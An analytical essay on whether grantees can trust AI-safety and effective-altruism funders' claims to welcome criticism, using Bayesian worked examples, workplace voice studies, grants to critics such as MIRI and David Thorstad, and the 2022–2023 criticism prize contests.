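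She has learned almost nothing, because the *likelihood ratio* is only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. This ratio is the probability of an observation if the funder is tolerant divided by its probability if the funder isn't.

Now suppose tolerant funders have a 30 percent chance of funding a *known critic*, someone they know has already criticized them publicly, and intolerant funders have a 5 percent chance. The table shows how each observation would change her original belief of 0.60.

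| What the grantee observes | Probability if tolerant | Probability if intolerant | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invitation to criticize | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| No invitation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| A grant to a known critic | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.90 |
| No grant to a known critic | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

A grant to a known critic is persuasive evidence that a funder tolerates criticism, because intolerant funders rarely make such grants. Most tolerant funders don't make them either, so a grantee shouldn't be very worried if her funder never has. But nearly every funder invites criticism, so the lack of an invitation should worry her more than an invitation should reassure her.

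Whether she should speak depends on the stakes as well. Suppose speaking is worth 1 to her and losing the grant would cost her 10. A tolerant funder never retaliates, and an intolerant one does so half the time. If p is her belief that the funder is tolerant, she gains on average by speaking when

1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 × 10 > 0

which is true when p is above 0.80. At 0.61, speaking would leave her about 0.9 worse off on average, so she stays quiet. At 0.90 it would leave her 0.5 better off.

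More invitations don't help much. Even if each one were independent evidence, she would need 19 to raise her probability from 0.60 past 0.80. And they aren't independent, since a funder that puts a friendly sentence in one announcement will probably put it in the next. A single invitation could persuade her only if intolerant funders issued one less than about 36 percent of the time. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so some intolerant funders might hold back. But a program officer who wrongly believes she is open to criticism can issue the invitation without lying.

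Another grantee with the same belief might reasonably act differently. If he has a second funder and would lose only 5 without this grant, his threshold is 0.60, and the invitation is just enough to persuade him to speak. If losing the grant would end his career in the field, a loss of 20, his threshold is 0.90, and even a grant to a known critic would leave him undecided.

### The argument from shared interests

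The example assumes that a funder would like to fake tolerance, but one that wants its money to do good needs to know when it is making mistakes, and its grantees are often the first to notice them. If both sides want the same thing, the funder is like Sally choosing the job that suits her, and grantees can take its invitation at face value. This is the best objection to dismissing the invitation because it is cheap talk. Open Philanthropy seems to have seen its own position this way. In *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, Levine (2018) described grantees as the organization's most valuable source of input and counted failing to have honest exchanges with them among the worst mistakes it could make.

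The objection works well for private comments about how a funder operates. Suppose a grantee wants to tell her program officer that the application form asks for the same budget twice. The funder wants to know, because the flaw wastes its staff's time too, and even a vain officer has little reason to hold the comment against her. Suppose also that an intolerant funder would retaliate against such a comment only one time in 20. If the comment is still worth 1 to her and the grant 10, she should speak even if she is certain the funder is intolerant, since she would lose only 0.5 on average from retaliation.

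Complaining about a form may not be worth much to her, though. If it is worth only 0.2, her threshold is back at 0.60, so she may not mention a problem the funder would gladly fix. An invitation helps here. If the funder writes that it is redesigning the form and wants comments by Friday, she can believe it, because a funder that didn't want comments would have no reason to ask for them.

Open Philanthropy's description of the feedback it wanted fits this case. When a reader of Levine's post suggested prizes for the grantees who most changed its mind, Open Philanthropy replied that it often wanted smaller feedback on how its processes affected grantees. It also welcomed criticism of its overall strategy, but that wasn't what it usually needed from grantees.

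The objection is much weaker for public criticism that embarrasses the funder. Suppose the same grantee wants to publish an essay arguing that the funder wasted $5 million on a project run by a friend of its chief executive. The funder could learn everything in the essay from a private letter. Publishing it also informs donors, journalists and other applicants, which may be very good for the field but is unpleasant for the people she criticizes. They can sincerely want the information and still wish she had sent it privately.

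A farsighted funder might welcome the essay anyway. Readers could add evidence or correct her mistakes, and good applicants might prefer a funder that takes public criticism well. But these benefits come slowly and go to the organization, while the essay immediately embarrasses particular people, who may also have a say in whether her grant is renewed. Some private criticism has the same problem. If she tells her program officer's manager that the officer has poor judgment, the organization may benefit, but the officer probably won't welcome it.

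Shared interests therefore justify believing a funder that asks for comments on its application form or for private doubts about an unannounced plan, but not assuming that "we welcome criticism" covers the essay about the $5 million.

### Open Philanthropy's advice to its program officers

Levine's post, published on March 30, 2018, describes internal guidance for program officers. It is still on the funder's website, with a note that it predates the funder's change of name and that some of it may be outdated. Levine wrote that grantees often fear for their funding if they criticize the funder, and that "by default, we do not get much pushback", so the organization worried that it was making mistakes that people knew about but weren't mentioning.

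Fear is only one possible reason for the lack of pushback. A reader of the post who was familiar with the animal movement suggested another: groups associated with effective altruism tended to get funded and others didn't. If a funder mostly supports people who already share its assumptions, they will have fewer objections, and the funder's tolerance for criticism will seldom be tested.

The table lists the six things the guidance encouraged officers to do, ordered roughly from least to most harmful to a funder that is intolerant of criticism.

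| Practice | Cost to an intolerant funder | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Build trusting relationships with leaders in the field | None, since it would want these anyway | Those leaders |
| Send grantees a periodic survey that allows or requires anonymity | The price of the survey and some unwelcome reading | The grantees surveyed |
| Draw out criticism with pointed questions | Some unpleasant conversations | The person questioned |
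| Volunteer valid criticisms of itself | Little, if it chooses which faults to mention | Whoever is listening |
| Talk to people who are powerful or habitually blunt | More unpleasant conversations | Those critics |
| Show appreciation for criticism and, when possible, make a tangible change | Nothing for the thanks, but possibly a lot for the change | The critic, and others if the funder announces it |

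An intolerant funder could easily imitate most of these, and outsiders wouldn't see them happening. Some of them can still draw out criticism without convincing anyone that the funder is tolerant. Levine suggested asking, for example, what *other people* might dislike about the organization's work. A grantee can then present her own complaint as someone else's, which makes it harder to punish her for it. If the question cut the chance of retaliation in the worked example from one half to one fifth, her threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. She would then speak at her original belief of 0.60, without having learned anything about the funder. Anonymous surveys work the same way if the answers don't reveal who wrote them.

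Funders can also get around the problem by talking to powerful or blunt people. Levine recommended people who are "too powerful to care what we think", and added that other funders can be a good source of criticism. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a nervous grantee can't learn from it how the funder would treat *her*, since people who don't need its money have no grant to lose. She would learn more if one of the blunt people depended on the funder and kept getting grants.

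Trusting relationships give grantees evidence that criticism is safe, but that evidence accumulates slowly. Someone who has criticized an officer five times over several years, and has had her next proposal judged fairly each time, has good reason to speak a sixth time. A newcomer can't see that history, and the guidance was aimed at leaders in the field, who probably already had less to fear.

Volunteered self-criticism is harder to assess. The guidance told officers to mention criticisms that they considered valid and were already working on, but even a funder that dislikes criticism can easily find a few harmless ones, much as a job applicant might name perfectionism as his greatest weakness. The practice may still make people more willing to speak. Researchers have tested this in an experiment with leaders who shared criticism of themselves (a later section covers the experiment and public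 changes of mind).

Only the practice of making tangible changes could be much harder for an intolerant funder than for a tolerant one. Levine wrote that the organization wanted critics to "feel rewarded rather than punished", even when it disagreed with them, and so tried to change something in response when it could. Either kind of funder could easily shorten a form, but an intolerant one would find it far harder to admit that a favorite program had failed and close it because a grantee said so. A policy of changing something even when staff disagree risks producing token changes, which would please the critic but give her little evidence of the funder's tolerance.

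The guidance encouraged program officers to do these things but did not require them to, and it did not commit Good Ventures to anything.

### What employees do when managers ask for their views

Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* summarizes two studies, published by Detert and Burris in 2007, of whether employees speak up more to managers who seem open to it. Both took place in a chain of casual restaurants. In the first, Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general managers, how safe they felt speaking up and how often they did so. In the second, they followed 223 shift managers over ten months.

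Managers' openness was the leadership behavior most consistently related to speaking up. The second study measured two leadership behaviors, and only openness was still related to speaking up after adjusting for how much employees had spoken up before. Employees with more open managers felt safer, which explained part of the relationship in the first study and all of it in the second. The effects were modest, with leadership accounting for an additional 6 percent of the variation in speaking up in the first study and 2 percent in the second (8 percent without the adjustment for earlier behavior).

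These results give some support to the view that invitations matter, because much of what makes a manager seem open takes little effort. But Detert and Burris distinguished managers who merely profess openness, for example through an open-door policy, from those whose behavior welcomes criticism. The employees were rating behavior they saw at work, which a grantee who talks to her program officer a few times a year has less chance to observe. All the data in the first study also came from the employees themselves, so outspoken employees may have described their managers more kindly.

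Detert and Burris suspected that the effect might be larger elsewhere, because restaurant workers can take their skills to "the store down the street" if speaking up goes badly. An AI safety researcher who loses Coefficient Giving's support often has no comparable funder to turn to. If Detert and Burris were right, a funder's behavior could influence its grantees more than these managers influenced their staff.

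In another study, researchers examined invitations that employees suspect are insincere. They surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare institution, out of 325 invited. The employees rated on seven-point scales how much opportunity they had to give their views, how far their manager disregarded those views, how often they spoke up and how much conflict their team had. Employees who reported more opportunity also reported speaking up more (regression coefficient 0.30), but this relationship was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their views more (interaction coefficient −0.21). Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

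The researchers concluded that employees speak up less when they are asked for their views and then ignored. Their figures fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they surveyed everyone only once and people who rarely speak up may also assume that nobody would listen. The negative coefficient shows that opportunity helped less where disregard was greater, not that an insincere invitation is worse than none. The researchers also measured opportunity partly by asking employees whether they could influence decisions, and an invitation alone doesn't give people that influence. These employees worried that speaking up would be useless, whereas a grantee may worry about losing her income.

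The researchers put the same questions to 19 managers, and 14 answered. On average, these managers rated managers' disregard at 2.50, while the employees rated it at 2.08. The difference is small and comes from very few managers, but if the managers' ratings were accurate, the employees trusted the invitations slightly more than they should have.

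## Funding known critics

In the worked example, a grant to a known critic raised the grantee's belief that her funder was tolerant from 0.60 to 0.90, because an intolerant funder had only a 5 percent chance of making such a grant. Real grants to critics vary widely, and an intolerant funder could easily make some of them.

### What makes such a grant strong evidence

Suppose a researcher publishes an essay arguing that her funder's leaders back their friends' projects regardless of results. A year later she applies for a renewal without having retracted anything. Another applicant, who has never criticized the funder, could do the work equally well, but the funder chooses the critic. A funder that didn't tolerate criticism would very rarely do this, because it would have a respectable excuse to turn down someone who had publicly embarrassed its leaders.

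The renewal would be weaker evidence that the funder tolerates criticism if any one of several details were different. If she had complained only in a private letter, the leaders would have been less embarrassed and could have forgiven her more easily. If her essay had attacked an AI company, or argued that AI isn't dangerous, they might not have minded it at all. If nobody else could do the work, they might have renewed her grant while still resenting her. If she had withdrawn the essay first, the renewal might have rewarded the retraction, which would teach other grantees to keep quiet. If she had written the essay only after the grant, the funder would have had nothing to forgive when it decided.

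The table shows an illustrative number for each case. In every row, a tolerant funder has a 30 percent chance of making the grant, and the grantee watching starts out 60 percent confident that the funder is tolerant.

| Who got the grant | Probability if intolerant | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public critic of the funder who retracted nothing and had an equally good rival | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
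| The same critic, but she had complained only in private | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| The same critic, but nobody else could do the work | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| The same critic, but her target was a company or a worldview | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| The same critic, but she had withdrawn the criticism | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| The same critic, but she wrote only after the grant | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

In the earlier example, the grantee would speak only if her belief was above 0.80. With these numbers, one missing condition is enough to keep her quiet. Outsiders can check most of the conditions by reading the criticism and comparing its date with the grant's, but they can seldom tell whether there was an equally good rival, because funders rarely publish the proposals they reject.

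### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The best-known critic among Open Philanthropy's grantees is probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four general support grants.

| Year | Amount | How Open Philanthropy explained it |
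|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | It saw value in MIRI but had strong reservations about its research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | An outstanding outside researcher had praised one of MIRI's results |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | A committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | A committee set the amount |

In the early years, the criticism came from the funder. Open Philanthropy increased MIRI's funding even though its technical advisers' opinions had left it skeptical of MIRI's research, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). It thought the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other AI safety research. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy would fund research it doubted. But Open Philanthropy also listed MIRI's "value alignment with us" among its reasons,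 and the grant doesn't show how it would treat a grantee who attacked its own judgment.

By 2020, MIRI depended heavily on grants. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the previous one would cover roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (Good Ventures, 2020) lists Good Ventures' share of the new grant as $6,243,750, or about four-fifths.

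In 2021, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attacked Biological Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that Open Philanthropy had commissioned to forecast when AI would transform the world. The report estimated how much computation this would take by comparing AI systems with biological ones, such as the human brain. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner and rejected the whole method. He wrote his critique largely as a dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and with a character called OpenPhil.

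The essay was public and named the funder, but it criticized a forecast, not how the funder treated people or spent its money. Yudkowsky later came closer to criticizing its spending in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he wrote that Open Philanthropy had held badly founded beliefs about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

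Open Philanthropy's side publicly answered the 2021 essay. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quoted him at length to avoid misrepresenting him, and objected that he gave a misleading impression of what the report assumed. The reply was civil, but it required little sacrifice from the funder.

Open Philanthropy apparently stopped funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its four grants, plus $150,000 it recommended for retraining programmers to work on AI safety, add up to $14.76 million. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on MIRI gave the total as "over $14.7 million" in July 2022, so no sizable new grant seems to have followed by then. The 2020 grant was meant to last two years, so Yudkowsky published his attack in the year it was due to run out. A frightened grantee could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy had dropped MIRI because of the essay.

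But MIRI had begun to scale back its research in late 2020, before the essay. MIRI (2024) wrote that it hadn't needed to raise more money for some time, thanks to major support in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions, and that it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves.

In 2023 MIRI shifted its focus to warning the public and policymakers, and it wasn't sure that the funders of its old research would want to pay for this. An officer could have doubted the new plan without resenting Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in December 2024, said that his instinct since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. This is close to Yudkowsky's view. But he also thought that most concrete progress came from people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was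 a small part of the work needed. Someone who believes that might well prefer other grantees to MIRI.

The sequence of events therefore can't show that the essay cost MIRI money. Suppose a grantee initially thinks there was a 20 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would drop MIRI over the essay. She also thinks that, even without the essay, there was an 80 percent chance that MIRI would have received nothing new by mid-2022, because it was shrinking and well funded. Learning that no grant followed should raise her first estimate only to about 24 percent. She would learn much more from knowing whether MIRI had asked for a renewal and what the staff had said about it.

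The sequence doesn't prove that the grantmakers tolerate criticism either. Every grant in the table came before the 2021 essay, so none could have been a response to it.

MIRI found support elsewhere. In 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match the first $1.6 million (MIRI, 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports a total of about $3.4 million, including the match, against a target of $6 million. The match is some evidence against the anonymous authors' fear that offending one funder means offending all of them, at least for a critic as prominent as Yudkowsky. But it isn't much evidence that the Survival and Flourishing Fund tolerates criticism of itself, because Yudkowsky had attacked a different funder.

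### Other critics who were funded or refused

The philosopher David Thorstad has written at length against longtermism and sometimes against effective altruism more broadly. He did some of this while working at the Global Priorities Institute, a research center closely associated with longtermism. A participant in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* praised the institute for employing someone who repeatedly and harshly criticized its most famous theory. Employing a critic is better evidence of openness to criticism than a polite invitation, but disagreement is normal among philosophers at an academic institute, and Thorstad was criticizing an idea rather than the institute's management.

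A grant Thorstad received from Manifund, probably in 2023, was more unusual because it paid for the criticism itself. In a proposal named after his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, he asked for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting, social media and text-to-speech software. He warned readers that if they thought the near-term risk of extinction was very high, he "might be among the worst people ever born". Within 12 hours he had more than he had asked for. Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,000, saying that he disagreed with much of the blog but that it helped keep longtermist causes honest. Chen added that he would especially like to know what Thorstad thought of Manifund's own grantmaking program.

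Thorstad published his criticism before the grant, and it stayed up afterwards. But he had mostly criticized a worldview, and $2,000 is very little even for a funder as small as Manifund. Chen called it a "very small cost" and later thought he might have been too quick to give the larger amount. He attributed this to comparing it with bigger grants, not to anything Thorstad had written. The grant shows that Chen will fund views he disagrees with, but a grantee of Coefficient Giving can't learn much from it about her own funder.

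Prizes and public credit reward past criticism, as when the Happier Lives Institute received credit for its critique of GiveWell's deworming estimates. A grant for future work matters more to a nervous grantee, because that is the money she fears losing.

Refusals are much harder to document than grants. Habryka's organization lost Good Ventures' support, but so did groups that hadn't attacked the donor. One commenter with an interest in AI policy claimed that Open Philanthropy had blocked or held back several efforts to warn policymakers bluntly about the dangers of AI. The commenter expected the funder to say that the people involved were too inexperienced, and accepted that some of its gatekeeping might have prevented harm. If the account is accurate, these people suffered for being blunt about AI, not for criticizing Open Philanthropy.

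Muehlhauser, who was in a position to know, warned in his 2024 post that outsiders can't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal alone, and that most guesses he had encountered about why Open Philanthropy had refused someone were wrong. But this means outsiders can't rule out retaliation either. Grant databases make retaliation even harder to detect because they list the critics a funder paid but not those it turned away.

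### Muehlhauser's list of critics of AI companies

In the same 2024 post, Muehlhauser wrote that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees. A reader asked for examples, and in January 2025 Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, posted a "convenience sample" of easy-to-find examples that a colleague had gathered. It included criticism by Open Philanthropy's own staff as well as its grantees.

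Of the list's 32 entries, 29 were posts on X from 18 accounts, including six posts from one account. The other three were a safety scorecard for AI companies that several grantees had helped to grade, an open letter that several grantees had signed, and an essay on Anthropic's research.

Habryka asked whether Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect who was on the list, had ever received money from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser's colleague checked and found that neither Piper nor another Future Perfect journalist on the list belonged there. Habryka also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again, depending partly on how much more money the center could use.

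After these corrections, the list still shows that people could publicly criticize AI companies while working for Open Philanthropy or after receiving its money. This matters because some of the funder's leaders had personal ties to the industry. If criticizing a company had automatically ended a person's funding or employment, the colleague would have had trouble finding so many examples. The list is weaker evidence for what the reader had asked about, because most entries came from personal accounts rather than official statements by grantees.

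Muehlhauser's evidence also doesn't show whether the criticism came before or after the funding. The Alignment Research Center received its grant in 2022, according to Habryka, while Neyman's post is from 2024. To show that such criticism doesn't hurt a grantee, Muehlhauser would have needed examples of people who criticized a company and then received a grant or renewal.

Which company a critic targets may matter too. One critic of Open Philanthropy guessed that its staff no longer minded attacks on OpenAI, because their relationship with that company had already collapsed. The same critic thought criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for someone who said the company was harmful or should stop, without offering any praise. The list did include an essay on Anthropic's research, but doubting a company's technical results is milder than calling for it to shut down.

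A grantee can't learn much from any of this about what would happen if she criticized Open Philanthropy itself. Even a list of grantees who had done so would be weak evidence if someone compiled it by looking for successes. Suppose 40 of the funder's critics apply for grants and four succeed, while 400 other people apply and 80 succeed. The funder can truthfully name four critics it has paid, even though only 10 percent of critics succeeded, compared with 20 percent of other applicants. The critics' proposals might also have been worse, so a fair test would compare critics and noncritics whose work outside reviewers had rated equally. A funder could run that test with its own records, but outsiders can't.

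### Dependence, token critics and contrarianism

Some people will suspect that a grant to a critic is meant to quiet her. A researcher with a university salary can write what she likes about a funder, but once the funder pays 60 percent of her budget, criticizing it could put her income at risk. She may start sending her complaints privately or choosing safer subjects without being asked. If intolerant funders know this, they have a reason to fund critics. Suppose it raises their chance of making such a grant from 5 to 15 percent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 2, and a grantee who sees the grant puts the probability that the funder tolerates criticism at 0.75 instead of 0.90.

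This didn't happen in the clearest cases. Yudkowsky published his attack in the second year of a grant that covered much of MIRI's budget. After his grant, Thorstad reported posting every two weeks, and he began new series against ideas common among longtermists. But Yudkowsky was famous, and Thorstad had a salary from elsewhere and a grant too small to live on. Someone with only one possible employer might behave very differently. A funder can reduce the danger by paying for several years at once, or by covering a smaller share of the critic's budget so that she could survive losing it. Open Philanthropy aimed in 2017 to provide about half of MIRI's budget, a share that most organizations would still worry about losing.

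A funder could also choose a critic who won't do it much harm. It might pay a polite academic to question its discount rate, then mention him whenever anyone accuses it of groupthink. The best safeguard is to consider how much the criticism hurts the funder and how much the funder spends on it. A funder intolerant of criticism could easily have matched Chen's $2,000, although Chen also invited Thorstad's opinion of Manifund without needing to. A funder with hundreds of grantees can afford one mild critic, but would find it much harder to pay full salaries to several people who keep calling its biggest grants mistakes. A pattern of such grants is therefore better evidence than any one of them.

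It isn't always easy to tell which critics are weak. In May 2025, Trammell, an acquaintance of Thorstad's, wrote in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* that every important argument Thorstad had made against longtermism had been refuted before he wrote it. His example was an argument by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, who claim that a dollar spent on watching for asteroids does more than twice as much good in the long run as a dollar to GiveWell's top charity does in the short run. If so, and if no short-term option beats that charity, the best use of a dollar always does most of its good in the far future. Thorstad had replied that few decisions are like this, since people can rarely foresee such distant effects, but he made an exception for an asteroid survey. Trammell thought the original argument held even with this concession. Another participant answered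 that most longtermists spend their money on AI, where effects are much harder to predict, so Thorstad's doubts still apply to what they do.

If Trammell is right, Thorstad's critics ignored him because they had already heard his arguments, and paying him to continue was a poor use of money. This is the most serious of the three objections. A funder that gives applicants a bonus for being critics will attract people who are good at disagreeing but may not be good at anything else. Other applicants will notice and exaggerate their own disagreements.

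A funder can tolerate critics without favoring their proposals, and can reject every bad one. An outside reviewer can help its staff tell a bad proposal from one whose author has merely annoyed them. In 2017, a machine learning researcher's review persuaded Open Philanthropy to take MIRI's research more seriously.

A funder can also give a critic money and still ignore her arguments. Matthew Barnett, who disagrees with many common views about the dangers of AI, wrote in the discussion of Muehlhauser's posts that people hadn't unfairly maligned or censored him much but had largely ignored his arguments. A funder can treat a critic this way without being intolerant, but a critic who expects no reply has less reason to speak.

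### What to watch after the grant

These explanations are hard to tell apart when a funder announces a grant to a critic, but they imply different outcomes over the next few years.

| Explanation for the grant | The critic afterwards | The funder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The funder is tolerant | Criticizes it whenever she sees reason to | Judges her renewal on its merits, even after new criticism |
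| The funder is buying quiet | Criticizes it less, or only in private | Keeps paying while she stays mild and stops if she doesn't |
| The funder wants a token critic | Carries on without bothering anyone important | Advertises the grant and refuses sharper critics |
| The funder rewards contrarianism | Disagrees more often and less carefully | Funds other critics whose work outside reviewers rate poorly |

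The critic's behavior alone can be misleading. She might write less about the funder because it fixed what she had complained about, or because she is busy with the work it's paying her to do. Comparing her with similar critics who received no money helps, as does checking whether she now criticizes other funders less too.

A critic's next renewal is more informative, especially if she has published something new and unwelcome in the meantime. Thorstad never tested Manifund this way, at least for his blog. He reported that he was "all set for now". Yudkowsky's case came closer to such a test, but outsiders don't know whether MIRI asked Open Philanthropy for more funding.

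A large grant from Coefficient Giving to MIRI today would be much stronger evidence that it welcomes criticism than the grants it made before 2021. Yudkowsky has now publicly attacked the funder's forecasts and their influence on its grants, and he manages without its money. But such a grant would make sense only if staff thought MIRI's campaign to warn the public was worth funding, and they could reasonably think it isn't.

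## Prize contests for criticism

A funder that offers prizes for criticism of itself commits to more than one that only invites criticism, because it can't recover the prize money or the weeks of judging if it dislikes the entries. But the funder also writes the question, appoints the judges and picks the winners. If its leaders don't want to hear that they favor their friends, they can hold a contest about when AI will arrive, ask their own staff to judge it and give first prize to a polite essay about computer chips. A known critic, by contrast, has already chosen what to criticize without the funder's input.

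Suppose 20 percent of tolerant funders and 10 percent of intolerant ones hold contests. A grantee who is 60 percent confident that her funder is tolerant should become 75 percent confident when it announces one. That is still below the 80 percent she needed in the earlier example to publish her criticism.

### Four contests in 2022 and 2023

The broadest contest covered effective altruism as a whole. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered $100,000 for "criticism and red teaming" of anything from the movement's moral philosophy to its organizations' records. Red teaming means looking for the strongest case against a plan, whatever one thinks of it. The money came from a regranting program of the Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund.

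That September, the Future Fund opened a contest with much larger prizes. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI. That month, GiveWell also announced its Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of the estimates it uses to compare charities. Open Philanthropy (2022) praised the Future Fund's competition as "openness to criticism", and in March 2023 it opened a smaller successor.

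Both AI contests were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor.

| Contest | Prize money | Question | Judges | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | $120,000 for 31 of 341 entries | What is wrong with effective altruism's ideas, organizations or practices? | A named panel, mostly from within the movement | Some judges said they had learned something important |
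| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | $15,000 to $1.5 million each, probably never paid | How likely is AGI by 2043 or 2100, and how likely is it to cause a catastrophe? | The fund, with a check by outside forecasters | None, because FTX went bankrupt |
| Change Our Mind Contest, 2022 | About $100,000 for 49 entries | What is wrong with GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates? | GiveWell | One estimate expected to change by 5–10 percent |
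| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 for 6 of 135 entries | How likely is AGI by 2043, and how likely is it to cause a catastrophe? | An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy's staff | Judges' views did not move "a ton" |

The Future Fund was unusually exact about what would count as changing its mind. Beckstead estimated a 15 percent chance that, if someone built AGI by 2070, loss of control over it would kill everyone or ruin humanity's future. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure to 7 or 35 percent, and more for a larger change. A reader pointed out that nobody could win by showing that the fund was working on the wrong aspects of AI, or that another cause deserved its money more. The fund replied that it wanted to start with something it could judge fairly cleanly. That is a sensible way to run a contest, but it offered no prize to a critic who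 accepted all the fund's probabilities and thought it chose bad grantees.

Beckstead also admitted that entrants had reason to distrust the judges, who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and might not want to acknowledge a mistake. The fund therefore asked Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The panel would read some of the most popular entries and identify any entrants to whom it would have given a prize. A funder intolerant of criticism might mind this more than the prize money, because outsiders could find that it had ignored a good argument. None of the other contests had such a strong safeguard, but nobody learned how well it worked. After the fund's staff resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

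Open Philanthropy (2023) used only its own employees as judges. It kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor essays to one judge's beliefs, but this also meant that no judge had to admit publicly to having been wrong. Before the judges read any essays, their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent, and of catastrophe from about 5 to 50 percent. An essay could therefore change one judge's mind a great deal and still leave her within the range of her colleagues' opinions.

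Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the six winners, who were generally less worried about AI than the judges. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. A second-prize essay argued that AI systems are less than 1 percent likely to deceive their developers about their aims by default. The forum page *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also lists essays with the opposite message, including one arguing that AGI is likely to go badly unless the world changes course.

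Some readers concluded that Open Philanthropy was itself becoming less worried, and one was upset that this was happening just as the danger was becoming urgent. Schukraft replied that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their views, so the winners were bound to be more skeptical. He added that he wouldn't interpret the essays "as collectively moving our views a ton". He had warned in the announcement that the judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, but he didn't identify which arguments had persuaded anyone.

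The essays' small effect isn't a sign of intolerance, but outsiders can't tell whether the funder found them unconvincing or had decided beforehand not to be convinced. A reader of the Future Fund's announcement worried that if nobody won, the fund might conclude that its views had withstood the best available criticism, when entrants had only misunderstood why it held them.

GiveWell gave outsiders much more to check. One of its researchers went through all 49 entries, found 100 separate suggestions and recorded whether staff planned to work on each and how urgently. GiveWell expected one first-prize entry to change its estimate for a water chlorination program by very roughly 5 to 10 percent, and published a reply to each of that entry's main points. It defended leaving out a study the entrants wanted included, and conceded that one of its calculations probably contained an error. It also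 admitted that several entries had focused on a malaria calculation it already knew was confusing and badly structured. Staff had fixed it internally months earlier but hadn't published the new version.

GiveWell also gave up some control over who got paid. Ten entries won $5,000 or $20,000, and each of the other 39 received $500 for proposing a change that could make a material difference, whether or not GiveWell agreed with it. (It made a separate $20,000 award for an earlier critique of its deworming estimates.) Still, most of this criticism was about spreadsheets, and an organization proud of its transparency can admit to a wrong formula fairly comfortably. GiveWell didn't expect the criticism to add or remove any recommended charities.

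### Which criticism the rules favored

The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest attracted objections before anyone had won it. Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, praised it for existing and for paying well, but thought it invited criticism only within a framework that effective altruists took for granted. He listed 21 parts of that framework, including utilitarianism, the distribution of money through grant applications, and belief in the movement itself.

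The organizers' main question was how far an entry had changed a judge's mind about something important. Mowshowitz liked this question and thought they should have stopped there. They also listed virtues they would look for, such as being constructive, and he objected that people who must bring a solution with every problem will report fewer problems. He also thought a panel of insiders would discourage anyone with news that insiders didn't want to hear. He conceded that he was describing the impression the rules gave, which their literal wording didn't always support.

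Scott Alexander argued almost the opposite in Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. Psychiatrists, he wrote, cheerfully agree that their profession is systemically racist, but some get angry if asked why they prescribe s-ketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. Unlike the general charge of racism, that question suggests that the doctor listening may be failing her own patients. His example from effective altruism was Nuño Sempere's review arguing that Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform had done less good than its other programs. Alexander could name people who would gain or lose status if Sempere was right. In a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he said he was opposing the claim that organizations accept specific criticism to fend off criticism of their whole paradigm.

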